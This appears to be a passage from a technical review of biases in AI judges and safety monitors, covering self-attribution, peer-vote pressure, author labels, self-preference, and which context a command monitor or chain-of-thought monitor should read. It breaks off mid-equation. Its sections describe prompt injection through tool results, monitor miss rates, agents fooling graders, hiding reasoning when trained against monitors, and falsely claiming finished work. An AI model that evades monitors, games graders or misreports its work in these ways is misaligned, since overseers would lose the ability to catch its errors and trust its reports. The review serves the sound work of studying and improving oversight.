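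An early experiment with stored verdicts is only weak evidence against giving judges a memory, because it involved one prototype and a rough measure of what helps. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built a judge that checked whether coding agents had met 365 requirements across 55 tasks. They gave it a memory of its earlier judgments, expecting this to help with later ones, but removed it because one wrong judgment could lead to a chain of others. They measured the judge by its agreement with human evaluators, who had disagreed with each other on 10–30% of requirements before settling on a consensus. They also kept a component for retrieving passages from long logs in the finished judge, even though adding it had lowered agreement from 90.4% to 90.2% on one agent's work.

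### Other judges' votes

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, had six open-weight models decide whether content was unsafe. Each model judged an item alone and then again after reading a message. In one version, six invented colleagues all gave the wrong answer. In the control version, all six abstained. The six models formed a panel, which flagged an item when at least four of them did.

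| What the reviewers saw | False alarms, average reviewer | False alarms, panel |
|---|---|---|
| Only the item | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Six colleagues who abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Six colleagues who wrongly say "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% |

Majority voting reduced false alarms in the first two rows and increased them in the third. A majority can correct a minority's mistakes, but when most members flag nearly every harmless item, they outvote the few that don't. The false message made each reviewer worse individually, which differs from the shared errors in the earlier pooling formula. Even abstentions increased false alarms, although some of that increase may come from asking the same question twice.

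When the message contradicted the verdict a reviewer gave when its colleagues abstained, the reviewer switched from "safe" to "unsafe" 75% of the time, but from "unsafe" to "safe" only 17% of the time. As a result, false votes raised the panel's false-negative rate only from 6.3% to 7.7%. This kind of pressure on a monitor would mostly lead it to block harmless work.

Clear-cut items were more likely to flip. Among harmless items, 86% of those a reviewer had rated 0 out of 10 for severity flipped, compared with 65% of those it had rated higher. Temkit found the opposite, that uncertain items move most. The results may differ because six unanimous colleagues are a much stronger signal than a run of verdicts on unrelated items. Flip rates also varied widely among four OpenAI models. Across three datasets, GPT-4o-mini switched on 78–95% of the harmless items it had first judged safe, GPT-4.1-mini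 on 8–20% and the newer GPT-5.4-mini on 12–58%.

Changing one's mind after six unanimous votes can be reasonable. If each colleague is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, six matching votes favour their answer by (0.7/0.3)⁶, or about 160 to 1. But AI judges tend to make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Two votes favour an answer by about 5 to 1. That shouldn't outweigh a confident reading of a question about gutting a fish, one of the harmless items on which all six reviewers switched to "unsafe".

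Judges can also react to what other agents said while the work was in progress. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) reports that showing judges this material changed their ratings of an identical answer, raising some judges' ratings and lowering others'. A developer therefore can't correct for the effect by subtracting a fixed amount from every judge's score.

### Real scores carry information

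Using random scores and invented colleagues is a harsh way to test how earlier verdicts affect a judge, because a real earlier score usually reflects something about the work. A judge that ignores a real score wastes evidence.

Suppose a judge reads the bookshop's patch and puts its quality at 4.2, with a typical error of 0.5. An earlier judge gave it 2.0, with a typical error of 1.0. By the weighting rule from the previous section, the earlier score deserves a weight of 0.5² / (0.5² + 1.0²) = 0.2, and the best estimate is

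0.8 × 4.2 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 3.76

With a pass mark of 4.0, the judge should reject a patch that it would have passed on its own reading. This is the right decision if both scores describe the same draft, in which case blending them lowers the typical error from 0.5 to 0.45.

In the bookshop, however, the 2 out of 5 was for the first draft, and the second draft fixes the fault that caused the low score. Suppose revisions usually add 1.5 points, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The old score then predicts 3.5 for the new draft, with an error variance of 1.0² + 1.0² = 2. Its weight falls to 0.25 / 2.25 = 0.11, and the weighted average is 4.12, which passes. A judge that treats the old score as a score for the new draft fails the agent for a fault the agent has already fixed. In a system that sends back only failed drafts, every old score a judge sees is a failing one, so this mistake always counts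 against the revised draft.

Some of GPT-4.1's behaviour looks like this kind of blending. On the summary that Kapetanovic and colleagues used to test warnings, each extra point of prior score raised GPT-4.1's own score by 0.27. A judge that gave the prior score that weight would have averaged 3.77, and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.82. But the note called the text a revision, so the prior score appeared to describe an earlier draft and deserved less weight than GPT-4.1 gave it. On a piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and the drop was almost the same whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. A judge using the prior score as evidence would have scored the text higher when it was 3.9. On the summary, the warning also stopped GPT-4.1 from responding to the size of the prior score, but GPT-4.1 still marked the text down by nearly half a point.

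Scores can help when the judge also sees the work they belong to. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges a scored reference answer to the same question. When the reference had a score between 1 and 4, several judges tended to give the new answer a similar score. A reference with full marks changed 35–49% of scores compared with having no reference, yet it produced some of the best agreement with human scores, so counting changed scores isn't enough to tell whether a reference makes judging worse.

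Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, showed the judge one scored example from a different question. Accuracy at picking the best of four answers rose one or two points from 71.7%. An example from an unrelated category helped as much as a high-scoring one from the same category, so the benefit probably came from showing the judge how to use the scale. Averaging eight separate scores raised accuracy to 81.5%, and adding the best kind of example raised it only to 81.7%. A developer can get the benefit of an example without a running history by putting the same chosen example into every fresh session.

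### What the remedies cost

Grading each item in a fresh session removes both earlier verdicts and neighbouring items, but the shared instructions must be sent again each time. Xie and Alanwar cite a 2026 study by Pipal and colleagues, which found that grading in batches of 25 to 100 items cut token costs by more than 80% and lowered accuracy by less than two points. Xie and Alanwar recommend grading ambiguous items one at a time and caching the shared instructions, which recovers most of the saving.

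Ambiguous items are hard to identify. The model that marked the student's answer "correct" gave that verdict a probability of 0.97 when it saw the answer alone, but in one of the batches it gave "partial" a probability of 1.00. A model's confidence is therefore not a reliable guide to which items need their own session. Temkit suggests considering the stakes as well, and using fresh sessions wherever a single wrong verdict would have serious consequences. The evidence for fresh sessions mainly concerns consistency, since Xie and Alanwar found batched grading about as accurate overall. A fresh session also prevents the judge from comparing an item with its neighbours, and that comparison is useful for choosing the best few proposals from a pile.

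Keeping a panel's reviewers separate takes no extra work, because the developer only has to collect every vote before showing any reviewer the others. Undoing the influence of other votes afterwards is harder. When Hu and Qu told one affected model to think independently, it reversed only 44% of the verdicts it had changed. They recommend testing each reviewer both alone and with the messages it will see in use before relying on the panel.

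Mixing the order of items is easy but helps less than using fresh sessions. In a small test, Temkit had three models judge 21 items in a single conversation. When all the good items came first, the rate of "no" verdicts rose as the conversation went on. Some of that rise was correct, since the later items were bad. Alternating good and bad items removed the drift, but the verdicts still differed from those in fresh sessions (d = −0.46).

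Repeating the batch in several orders and taking a majority vote helps only partly, because each item is still graded alongside the same other items. Xie and Alanwar found that votes over nine orders failed to reverse 52–60% of the changed decisions. If batching saves 80% of the cost, nine runs cost 1.8 times as much as grading every item separately. Even a majority vote over 15 different random batches disagreed with single-item grading on 8–18% of decisions.

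Li and Ding propose correcting the verdicts statistically. Their model estimates each item's quality together with the effect of the previous verdicts, the effect of coming first, and how strict the judge was in each batch. When they tested it on 100 new batches, 34 of 36 observed frequencies fell within its 95% prediction intervals. They show that shuffling and averaging is enough to find the best item in a pool but can mislead when a developer compares two groups, such as the patches from two coding agents.

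The reason is that acceptance rates don't rise in proportion to quality. In their model, an item of quality θ passes with probability 1 / (1 + e^−θ) when nothing in the context shifts the judge. Two patches from one agent, both of quality 1, pass 73% of the time. Two from another agent, of quality −1 and 3, have the same average quality but pass only 61% of the time. Collecting more verdicts makes the developer more confident in the false conclusion that the first agent's patches are better on average. The correction needs many shuffled batches of the same items, and a developer must refit it for each judge and task. It can then compare the two agents fairly, but a single review of a new patch before release provides too little data to use it.

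## Should a judge see the conversation that produced the work?

A judge that reads the conversation behind a patch also reads the agent's account of its own work. If the judge is the same model as the agent, the work can appear in the conversation as the judge's own. The two main ways developers withhold this history are to give the finished patch to a reviewer in a fresh session, or to let a monitor follow the agent's session while software removes the agent's own words.

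### The judge's own earlier turn

Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate the same action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured it in ten models by changing where the action appeared in the judge's context, a series of turns each labelled as the user's or the model's. In the baseline, they put the action in a user turn in a new context. In a second format, the action appeared as the model's previous turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

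The main coding test used problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues with tests that show whether a patch works. The researchers chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that the judges would see plausible but wrong patches. When the judge rated patches in a new context, its ratings separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. That fell to 0.92 when the judge rated its own previous turn and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. At 0.89, the judge rates a random broken patch above a random working one 11% of the time. The AUROC fell because ratings of broken patches rose more than ratings of working ones.

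Self-attribution also made judges more lenient about safety. The researchers planted comments in some of the code, disguised as maintainers' notes, that asked for insecure changes. They kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed. In one setting, self-attribution made a judge five times as likely to approve such a patch. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but 0 when the leak appeared to be its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were 5 to 10 times rarer. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer before it answered did not consistently improve its judgments.

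Simply telling a judge that it wrote the patch had little effect. The researchers showed judges the same insecure patches in a new context and either told them that they had written the patches, told them that another model had, or didn't mention who wrote them. Each judge's average ratings across these three conditions typically stayed within half a point on the ten-point scale.

A likely explanation is that a statement about authorship is one more fact about the patch, whereas a previous turn is something the model has to continue from. Khullar and colleagues suggest that training models to behave as coherent agents distorts their evaluations, since a harsh rating would contradict what the model has just done. The bias usually shrank or vanished when the judge's previous turn contained a patch written by another model, so it seems to require both that the patch appear in the judge's own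 turn and that it be text the judge would have produced. The experiments don't identify the mechanism inside the model, but they rule out a preference for the model's own style alone, because the text is identical in every format.

Adding "another model wrote this" to the prompt therefore helps little. Copying the patch and the relevant files into a new context avoids the problem, but loses the savings from reusing the agent's cached context.

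### Why fixed examples hide the bias

Developers often test a judge on a fixed set of labelled examples that people or other models wrote. Because the judge didn't write them, the test misses most of the bias, even if the prompt format matches the real system's. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as though they were its own, its AUROC was 0.99 in both self-attributed formats. A developer who saw only that result would conclude that an agent can safely check its own last patch.

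The developer might also choose the wrong pass mark. Suppose that the scores of working and broken patches each follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, and that their averages lie d standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. An AUROC of 0.99 corresponds to a gap of 3.3 standard deviations, and a pass mark halfway between the averages lets through 5% of the broken patches and rejects 5% of the working ones. The table shows what happens if the developer keeps that pass mark and self-attribution raises only the scores of broken patches.

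| What the judge rates | AUROC | Gap in standard deviations | Broken patches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed examples | 0.99 | 3.3 | 5% |
| Its own previous turn | 0.92 | 2.0 | 37% |
| A patch from the same reply | 0.89 | 1.7 | 46% |

Under these assumptions, the judge misses seven times as many faults when AUROC drops by only 0.07. Moving the pass mark to the new midpoint would cut the misses on previous turns to 16%, but the judge would then also reject 16% of the working patches.

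Tests on fixed examples can even show the opposite bias. In one test on essays, seven of the ten models were on average harsher on text presented as their own. Another test did find some bias, using 200 scenarios of phishing emails, fake support calls and similar situations. So fixed examples can reveal the bias, but a test that finds none doesn't rule it out. A better test has the model write its own patches and then compares its ratings of them in the working session with its ratings in a new context.

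These experiments used short, simple prompts, so they don't show how large the bias is after hours of work or after software has summarised a long session.

### Fresh sessions and planted errors

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether starting a fresh session helps a model find errors in a piece of work. The test used 30 pieces in Korean by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, such as a function that counted Saturdays as business days. The same model reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions.

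| Review | What the reviewer had | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Single self-review | The full conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The work and the original prompt | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second self-review | The full conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The first version reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives and that the ranking held in every run. When Song reused the records for later work, two problems emerged.

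The first concerned where some of the data came from. The session that managed the experiment had copied the reviews into structured files without keeping the raw model output. For one run of the single self-review, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song couldn't confirm that a model had written them and so excluded the run. That run had the lowest F1 of the self-review runs, 19.4%, so excluding it raised the self-review average from 24.5% to 27.1%.

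The second problem was that the fresh session came first only in the first run, which was the run the original statistical tests used. Song's new tests average the runs and report a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two conditions were equally good. The p-value is 0.004 for the fresh session's lead over the second self-review, 0.057 for its lead over the fresh session with the request, and 0.26 for its lead over a single self-review. Song therefore withdrew the claim that a fresh session beats the last two conditions, and also the claims that it beats single self-review on particular kinds of work and error. If the suspect run had been included, all three p-values would have been below the usual threshold of 0.05.

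Song calls the remaining result robust, but most of it also comes from the first run. The fresh session scored 18.5 points higher than the second self-review in that run, 2.5 higher in the next, and 0.2 lower in the last. Reviewers in fresh sessions also wrote in English while self-reviewers wrote in Korean, and the scoring software matched their findings against Korean descriptions of the errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which reuses the same records, reports that in several runs all 30 files share one timestamp. The experiment gives some reason to run a second review in a fresh session, but no reason to expect a fresh session to beat a first self-review.

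The benefit of a review also depends on how carefully the author has already checked the work. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had two coding models review their own drafts. The review helped GPT-5.5, but Claude Opus 4.7 gained little from it. Opus had spent 86 seconds on each task, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5, so it may already have caught most of what a reviewer could find. Some reviews made the work worse by replacing correct logic with logic that failed hidden tests.

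### Separate evaluators

A reviewer in a fresh session can still receive the requirements. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes Kleene, a code review system at GA technologies with three types of reviewer that start without the agent's conversation. One reads only the source code, another can also consult external sources, and the third looks through the project's rule files and opens the rules it considers relevant. In the bookshop, the third reviewer could find the ban on altering the payments database if someone had put it in a rule file.

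Anthropic described a more elaborate arrangement in March 2026, in which one agent expands a short request into a specification, a second builds the program, and a third evaluates it. The company had found that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see it was mediocre, especially in design, where no test can determine quality. The evaluator clicks through the running program as a user would and grades it against set criteria, each with a minimum score. In one stage of building a program for making video games, the level editor alone had 27 criteria.

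Separating the two agents did not by itself remove the leniency. The evaluator was still a language model, and it tended to be generous to the output of language models. In early runs it found real faults, reasoned that they weren't serious, and approved the work anyway. The engineer who built the system read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote the instructions, and needed several rounds of this to get reasonable grades. Separation helped because a standalone evaluator proved much easier to make sceptical than an agent judging its own work. That fits the results of Khullar and colleagues, since a new context removes only the leniency that comes from the judge's own earlier turn.

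This evaluator did not see the working conversation, but it agreed with the building agent before each stage on what would count as finished, and the two exchanged files throughout. The evidence for the design is informal. In the main comparison, the whole system produced a working game and a single agent produced a broken one, but the system cost more than 20 times as much and differed from the single agent in several ways besides the evaluator.

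A later version of the system used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. The evaluator was then a waste of money on tasks the model already handled reliably, but it still caught important gaps on harder ones. In an audio program, for example, it found a record button that switched on but recorded nothing.

### A monitor that cannot read the agent's prose

Unlike a reviewer of finished work, a monitor has to decide before a command runs whether to allow it. Claude Code's monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't read the agent's prose, which could persuade it, or the results of the agent's tools, which could contain a prompt injection (text planted in a file or web page to hijack an AI model that reads it). If a web page tells the agent to send the user's passwords to an outside address, the monitor doesn't read the page, but it can still see that the user didn't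 ask for that.

Anthropic tried two other arrangements on real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Putting the agent's prose and the tool results back made the monitor perform worse. Anthropic's explanation is that the monitor reads a short transcript more easily, and that the agent has fewer chances in it to present its actions favourably. The monitor missed the fewest cases when it read only commands, without even the user's messages, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Anthropic gives no figures for either comparison.

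As noted earlier, the chosen arrangement has a false alarm rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%. It missed 9 of 52 dangerous actions, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 30% for the miss rate. The monitor also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out of the user's systems.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had recognised the danger but mistaken something in the session for permission. A user who says "clean up the PR", for instance, has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The user's messages keep the monitor from blocking what the user asked for, but they also contain the remarks it misreads as consent. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the monitor's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

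Withholding tool results can keep the monitor from knowing where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123", which the user never mentioned, the monitor can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic's *permission modes*, a page of the product's documentation, describes how the monitor handles a similar problem. If the agent tries to delete a folder whose path is stored in a variable, and the monitor can't see its value, the monitor blocks the command. The agent can then try again with the full path written out.

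The monitor can also misjudge what the user has authorised. If a user says "don't push", the monitor blocks pushes only while that message stays in the transcript. The message may disappear when the software summarises a long conversation, which would lift the restriction, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that needs a guarantee. When one agent assigns work to another, its instruction replaces the user's message in the second agent's session, and everything in it looks authorised. Claude Code therefore checks the instruction before the second agent starts, while the monitor can still compare it with what the user said.

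An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), found much higher error rates on harder cases. It used 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target, the possible damage or the level of risk was not. The monitoring system let through 81% of the actions that it should have blocked, partly because 37% of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which Claude Code allows without consulting the monitor. Among the 160 actions that the monitor did judge, it still missed 70.3% of the bad ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the good ones. The requests were deliberately ambiguous, so these figures don't estimate the monitor's performance in ordinary use. The test also didn't include a version of the monitor that read more of the conversation, so we can't tell how many of the errors came from withholding part of it.

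The August 2026 study, in which the monitor blocked 89% of dangerous commands, was an easier test because the commands were plainly dangerous. It also found that the human testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat.

Another August result bears more directly on what a monitor should read. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones had succeeded. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the monitor more context, including whether a code repository was public, whether it contained unsaved work, and how to treat sensitive data. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.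 The post gives no false-alarm rate for these tests, so some of the improvement may have come from blocking more.

The facts in that extra context came from software, not from the agent. For example, Claude Code checks for unsaved work before a command that would discard it, and reports the result to the monitor. This gives the monitor more information without giving the agent another chance to justify its actions.

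### Showing the monitor what a command does

Even a complete conversation may not reveal what a command will do. For example, "make clean" runs instructions stored in a project file, so it could delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. For *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

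The experiment varied what an AI judge could read before deciding whether to approve each command. One possible input was the full dialogue, which included the agent's earlier messages and shortened tool results. Another was a record of the command's observed effects. To produce it, software first ran the command in a sealed copy of the workspace with no network access and recorded which files it changed, which passwords it read and which connections it tried to make. If the judge rejected the command, the software restored the workspace to its earlier state.

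| What the judge read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The full dialogue and the effects a model predicted | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The full dialogue and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The command and the observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Reading more of the dialogue prevented harm but led the judge to block even more safe commands, so it didn't clearly make the judge better at telling safe commands from harmful ones. Giving the judge observed effects reduced both harm and the blocking of safe commands. When the judge had those effects, adding the dialogue may have increased harm, which occurred in 8 tasks with the dialogue and 1 without it, though these numbers are small and each task was run only once.

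Wu and colleagues also ran Claude Code's own monitoring system, but with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the monitor instead of Anthropic's model. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, not far below the 71.6% without any approval step. With a monitor that used the same model but saw the observed effects, the figure fell to 6.9%. Because the model was substituted, the 62.7% figure doesn't measure Anthropic's product. But a stronger model wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because a dangerous task and its twin look identical to any judge that can't see the tool's code or its effects.

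Running commands in advance could miss a malicious tool that detects the sealed copy and behaves well until it reaches the real workspace. Neither of the paper's two benchmarks includes an attacker who adapts in this way. The method also covers only commands typed into a shell, so a direct edit that overwrites a configuration file would bypass it.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Commands and their effects show what an agent did but not always why. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues tested how much this reasoning helps a monitor. They compared monitors that read only the agent's actions, tool results and final answer, monitors that read only its reasoning, and monitors that read everything.

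Their score multiplies recall by the share of good items that the monitor doesn't flag. Random guessing scores 0.25, and the judge that caught 80% of faulty patches and passed 95.6% of good ones would score 0.76. Unlike F1, this score doesn't change when bad behaviour becomes rarer, so it allows a fair comparison between agents that misbehave at different rates.

GPT-5 did worst as a monitor when it read only the agent's actions, much better when it read only the reasoning, and best when it read everything. Some of the tests were coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, so any agent that passed must have cheated. In others, the researchers slipped a hint into a question and asked the monitor whether the hint had influenced the agent's answer. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may be better at reading the reasoning of other OpenAI models.

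The evidence is mixed. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* found that monitors often did better on filtered transcripts.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each monitor is meant to detect. An agent's final answer rarely reveals whether a hint influenced it, so a monitor that can't read the reasoning has little evidence. A command that deletes a shared database is visible without any reasoning, and showing the monitor the agent's explanation mostly gives the agent a chance to excuse it. The kind of text also matters, because an agent writes its messages for a reader, while its chain of thought is mainly a way of working out what to do. Guan and colleagues report a few cases in which an agent's final response fooled their monitors with text that seemed designed to fool the model grading the agent in training.

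Reasoning stays useful only while the agent has no incentive to disguise it. The same researchers trained one model with a reward for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Monitors became much worse at reading the model's reasoning, mostly because it wrote far less. Some of the reasoning shrank to single filler words such as "Weasel". A narrower penalty, for mentioning three particular topics, weakened monitoring in only one of 13 tests. If a developer uses a monitor's verdicts on reasoning as a training reward, the agent may learn to hide its reasons instead of changing its behaviour. Using the monitor only to block actions doesn't create that incentive if the blocks don't feed back into training.

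Some misconduct takes so little thought that the reasoning doesn't reveal it. When Guan and colleagues gave agents tasks with broken tools or missing information, some falsely claimed to have finished, and their reasoning showed no sign of the lie.

Developers can use both kinds of monitor. Anthropic treats its command monitor as a complement to one that reads reasoning. The command monitor can stop a dangerous command even if the agent has concealed its motives, and the reasoning monitor can detect a bad intention behind a command that looks harmless. Suppose the command monitor misses 17% of dangerous actions and the reasoning monitor misses 20%. If their errors are independent and either one can block an action, only 3.4% get past both. However, their false alarms nearly add up. If they wrongly flag 0.4% and 2% of harmless actions, together they would block about 2.4%, six times as many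 as the command monitor alone. Keeping the agent's reasoning out of the command monitor's context also prevents a persuasive argument from misleading both monitors.

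## Does hiding who produced the work make AI judges fairer?

Even in a fresh session, the prompt can reveal a lot about the author of a patch. It may give the author's name or type, such as "GPT-5.6" or "a human expert". It may also describe the author's past work with the judge, or what will happen to the author after the verdict, for example that the company shuts down models with low scores. A developer can delete all of this, and experiments give some reason to do so. But most of a judge's preference for its own work remains, because it hardly depends on names.

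### Labels on unchanged texts

The simplest way to test whether an author label affects a judge is to change the label and keep the work the same. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better of two texts, each accompanied by a sentence stating who wrote it. They used 100 pairs of explanations from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories, and ran every pair twice, swapping the labels the second time. GPT-4o chose the first story in 78 pairs when it was labeled human-written and the other AI-written, but in only 62 pairs after the swap, a net shift of 16 percentage points. At least 16 verdicts must have changed, and possibly more, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

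*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and more kinds of label. The table shows the net shift, in percentage points, towards the favoured label when the judges compared stories.

| Judge | "Human" over "AI" | "2025" over "1950" | "Educated" over "uneducated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 9 | 19 |
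| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 31 | 35 |
| Qwen3 235B | 25 | 29 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 71 | 65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 14 | 46 |

On the Reddit explanations, the human label shifted four of the judges by only 6 or 7 points. With 100 pairs, a shift that small could be chance. If six verdicts changed, all in the same direction, the p-value would be 0.03, but if eight changed in one direction and two in the other, the net shift would be the same and the p-value would be 0.11. A label that claimed authority had a larger effect, with GPT-4o shifting by 18 points on the explanations for "expert" and 7 for "human", both compared with "unknown source". Labels for the author's gender and ethnicity produced small shifts with no consistent direction.

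The researchers invented the labels, so an ideal judge that knew this would have ignored them. But in ordinary use an expert's name is evidence, and a judge that can't check a chemistry claim has some reason to rely on that name. More seriously, the judges' explanations didn't reveal the labels' influence. At most 2% of the explanations mentioned the human, AI or expert label, and they usually credited qualities such as clarity or completeness instead.

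Mentioning a label doesn't prove that it influenced the judge, either. On the Reddit explanations, Qwen3 235B referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, yet that label shifted its choices by only 3 points. A developer who wants to know whether a label matters has to swap it and compare the verdicts. All six judges are also old, so the sizes of these shifts are weak evidence about current models.

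Labels can also tell a model which text is its own. In a multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and then revise. A model may defer to an answer because a peer wrote it, or stick to one because it wrote that answer itself. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) treats both errors as a single identity bias and proposes anonymising the answers. The developer doesn't need to know which error a particular model tends to make, because removing the labels removes the cue for both. But a model can still defend its own argument if it recognises it without a label.

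### Self-preference without names

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good ones from others. If it came mainly from seeing names, hiding them would remove most of it. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* with eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family. Each model answered 620 clinical questions that practising US doctors had submitted to a medical AI service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the names hidden and the answers in random order.

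A model that ranks its own answer first may simply have written the best one. The researchers therefore compared the rank an answer got from its author with the ranks it got from everyone else:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the author

If a judge ranks its own answer second and the other judges rank it fourth on average, the self-preference is two places. The average across all judges and questions was 1.22 places. In the table, the ranks judges gave their own answers are calculated from the share of rival answers they ranked lower.

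| Judge | Average place it gave its own answers | Average place the others gave them | Self-preference, names hidden | Change when names were visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 | −0.12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 | −0.11 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 | +0.02 |
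| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 | −0.08 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 | −0.06 |

The last column covers 200 of the questions, for which the judges also ranked the answers with the author's name on each one. Average self-preference was 1.24 places without names and 1.15 with them. Hiding the names made judges slightly more biased, but the difference is only about 8% of the effect. The difference is statistically clear for the average, but Claude Opus 5 is the only individual judge for which it is clear. The experiment doesn't explain the difference, but judges may correct for an expected bias when they see their own names. The small effect of names fits Khullar and colleagues' finding that telling a judge it had written a patch barely changed its ratings.

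A judge that disagrees with the other seven isn't necessarily wrong, and a planned review by doctors was still incomplete when the paper appeared. But at least one of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol must have ranked its own answers too high. They gave their own answers average places of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.7, which add up to 4.1. In any ranking without ties, the places of three answers add up to at least 6 (1 + 2 + 3).

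Scores can hide this bias. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower out of 5 than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 94% of competing answers. A judge that scores every answer strictly will appear biased against its own answers when a developer compares its scores with those of more lenient judges. Ranks avoid this problem because every judge assigns the same eight places.

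Removing the marking criteria didn't help either. Self-preference was 1.26 places when the judges ranked by overall quality alone on 100 questions. It was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, when the same models conducted and then judged simulated patient consultations.

### How a judge favours its own work without recognising it

Training gives a model habits of wording and layout, along with opinions about what a good answer contains. These habits shape what it writes. When the same model later acts as a judge, the same weights process that text, and the text is easy for them to predict. Researchers measure this with perplexity. For a text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the earlier ones, it is

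perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Perplexity is 2 if the model gave every token a probability of one half, and 10 if it gave every token one tenth. Ansari and colleagues cite work by Koki Wataoka and colleagues, who found that AI judges tended to rate low-perplexity answers more highly than people did. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, so a model judging its own writing would tend to rate it more highly than people would, even if authorship plays no part in the rating.

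Shared opinions have the same effect. Suppose a model believes that disabling the "Pay" button is the right way to stop the bookshop's double charges. It will write that patch as an agent, and as a judge it will approve the patch no matter who wrote it.

Writing style can play almost no part when AI judges assess search rankers, which are programs that order existing documents by relevance to a query. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, found that AI judges were significantly biased towards rankers built on language models. Since those rankers hadn't written the documents, the most likely explanation is that judge and ranker agreed about what was relevant. In a preliminary test, they found no evidence that the judges were biased for or against AI-written text. This is consistent with judges preferring what they would have chosen themselves, rather than machine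 output in general.

Models from one family share many of these habits, so a sibling may be little better as a judge. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places closer to first than judges from other families did. This figure mixes a judge's own answer with its sibling's, and the researchers warn that their analysis can't separate the two effects. Their two averages do allow a rough estimate, however. Let a be the advantage an answer gets from its author, and b the advantage it gets from the author's sibling, both compared with the six judges from other families. Then

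(a + b) / 2 = 1.27

a − b/7 = 1.22

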